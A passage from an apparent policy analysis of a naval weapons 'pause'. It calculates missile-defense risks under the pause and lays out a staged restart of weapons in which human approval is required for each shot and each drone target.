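A deliberate attack is the hardest test. On the second night, the opponent fires four missiles at one ship, far enough apart for each defense to engage all of them. Under the pause rules, each missile has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent chance of getting through, so the chance of at least one hit is

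1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48 percent.

The ship's risk would have been about 19 percent with the interceptors automatic at full range, and 94 percent with only the gun. The plan is therefore much better than leaving only the gun on, but it more than doubles the risk compared with a full defense. A government that expected a deliberate attack should not accept the plan.

The plan can limit the damage from a second volley. Several missiles approaching together are strong evidence that more may follow, and the chance of attack probably rises above 22 percent. An agreement made before the pause therefore lets the group commander release the interceptors to their full range without waiting for the government. The strike missiles stay locked until the government decides how to respond.

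### Restarting in stages

The locks on the strike weapons shouldn't open automatically at hour 72. If both fleets knew when their strike missiles would become available, each would have reason to fear a launch immediately afterward. An automatic end to the pause would protect the group if its government forgot about it or couldn't reach it, but the ships can keep defending themselves while they wait. The government therefore decides at hour 60 whether to extend the pause, and the strike weapons stay locked if it sends no decision.

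If the government decides to restart, the group first tries to find and fix the fault that began the exchange, and accounts for every missing drone. The surveillance drones then resume closer flights. An hour later the interceptors return to their normal range, followed by the boats' guns, the armed drones and finally the strike missiles. The commander can stop after any stage if the opponent has held its fire. Each weapon comes back in a mode that requires approval for every shot, so that making it ready can't also fire it, as it did with Patriot in 2003.

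Operators give each armed drone new targets, because its old ones are three days out of date. An officer who had to approve all 20 drones in ten minutes would have 30 seconds for each and would probably approve them all. At five drones an hour, the officer has 12 minutes for each, and approving all 20 takes four hours. The group can wait that long because its guns and interceptors have stayed on.
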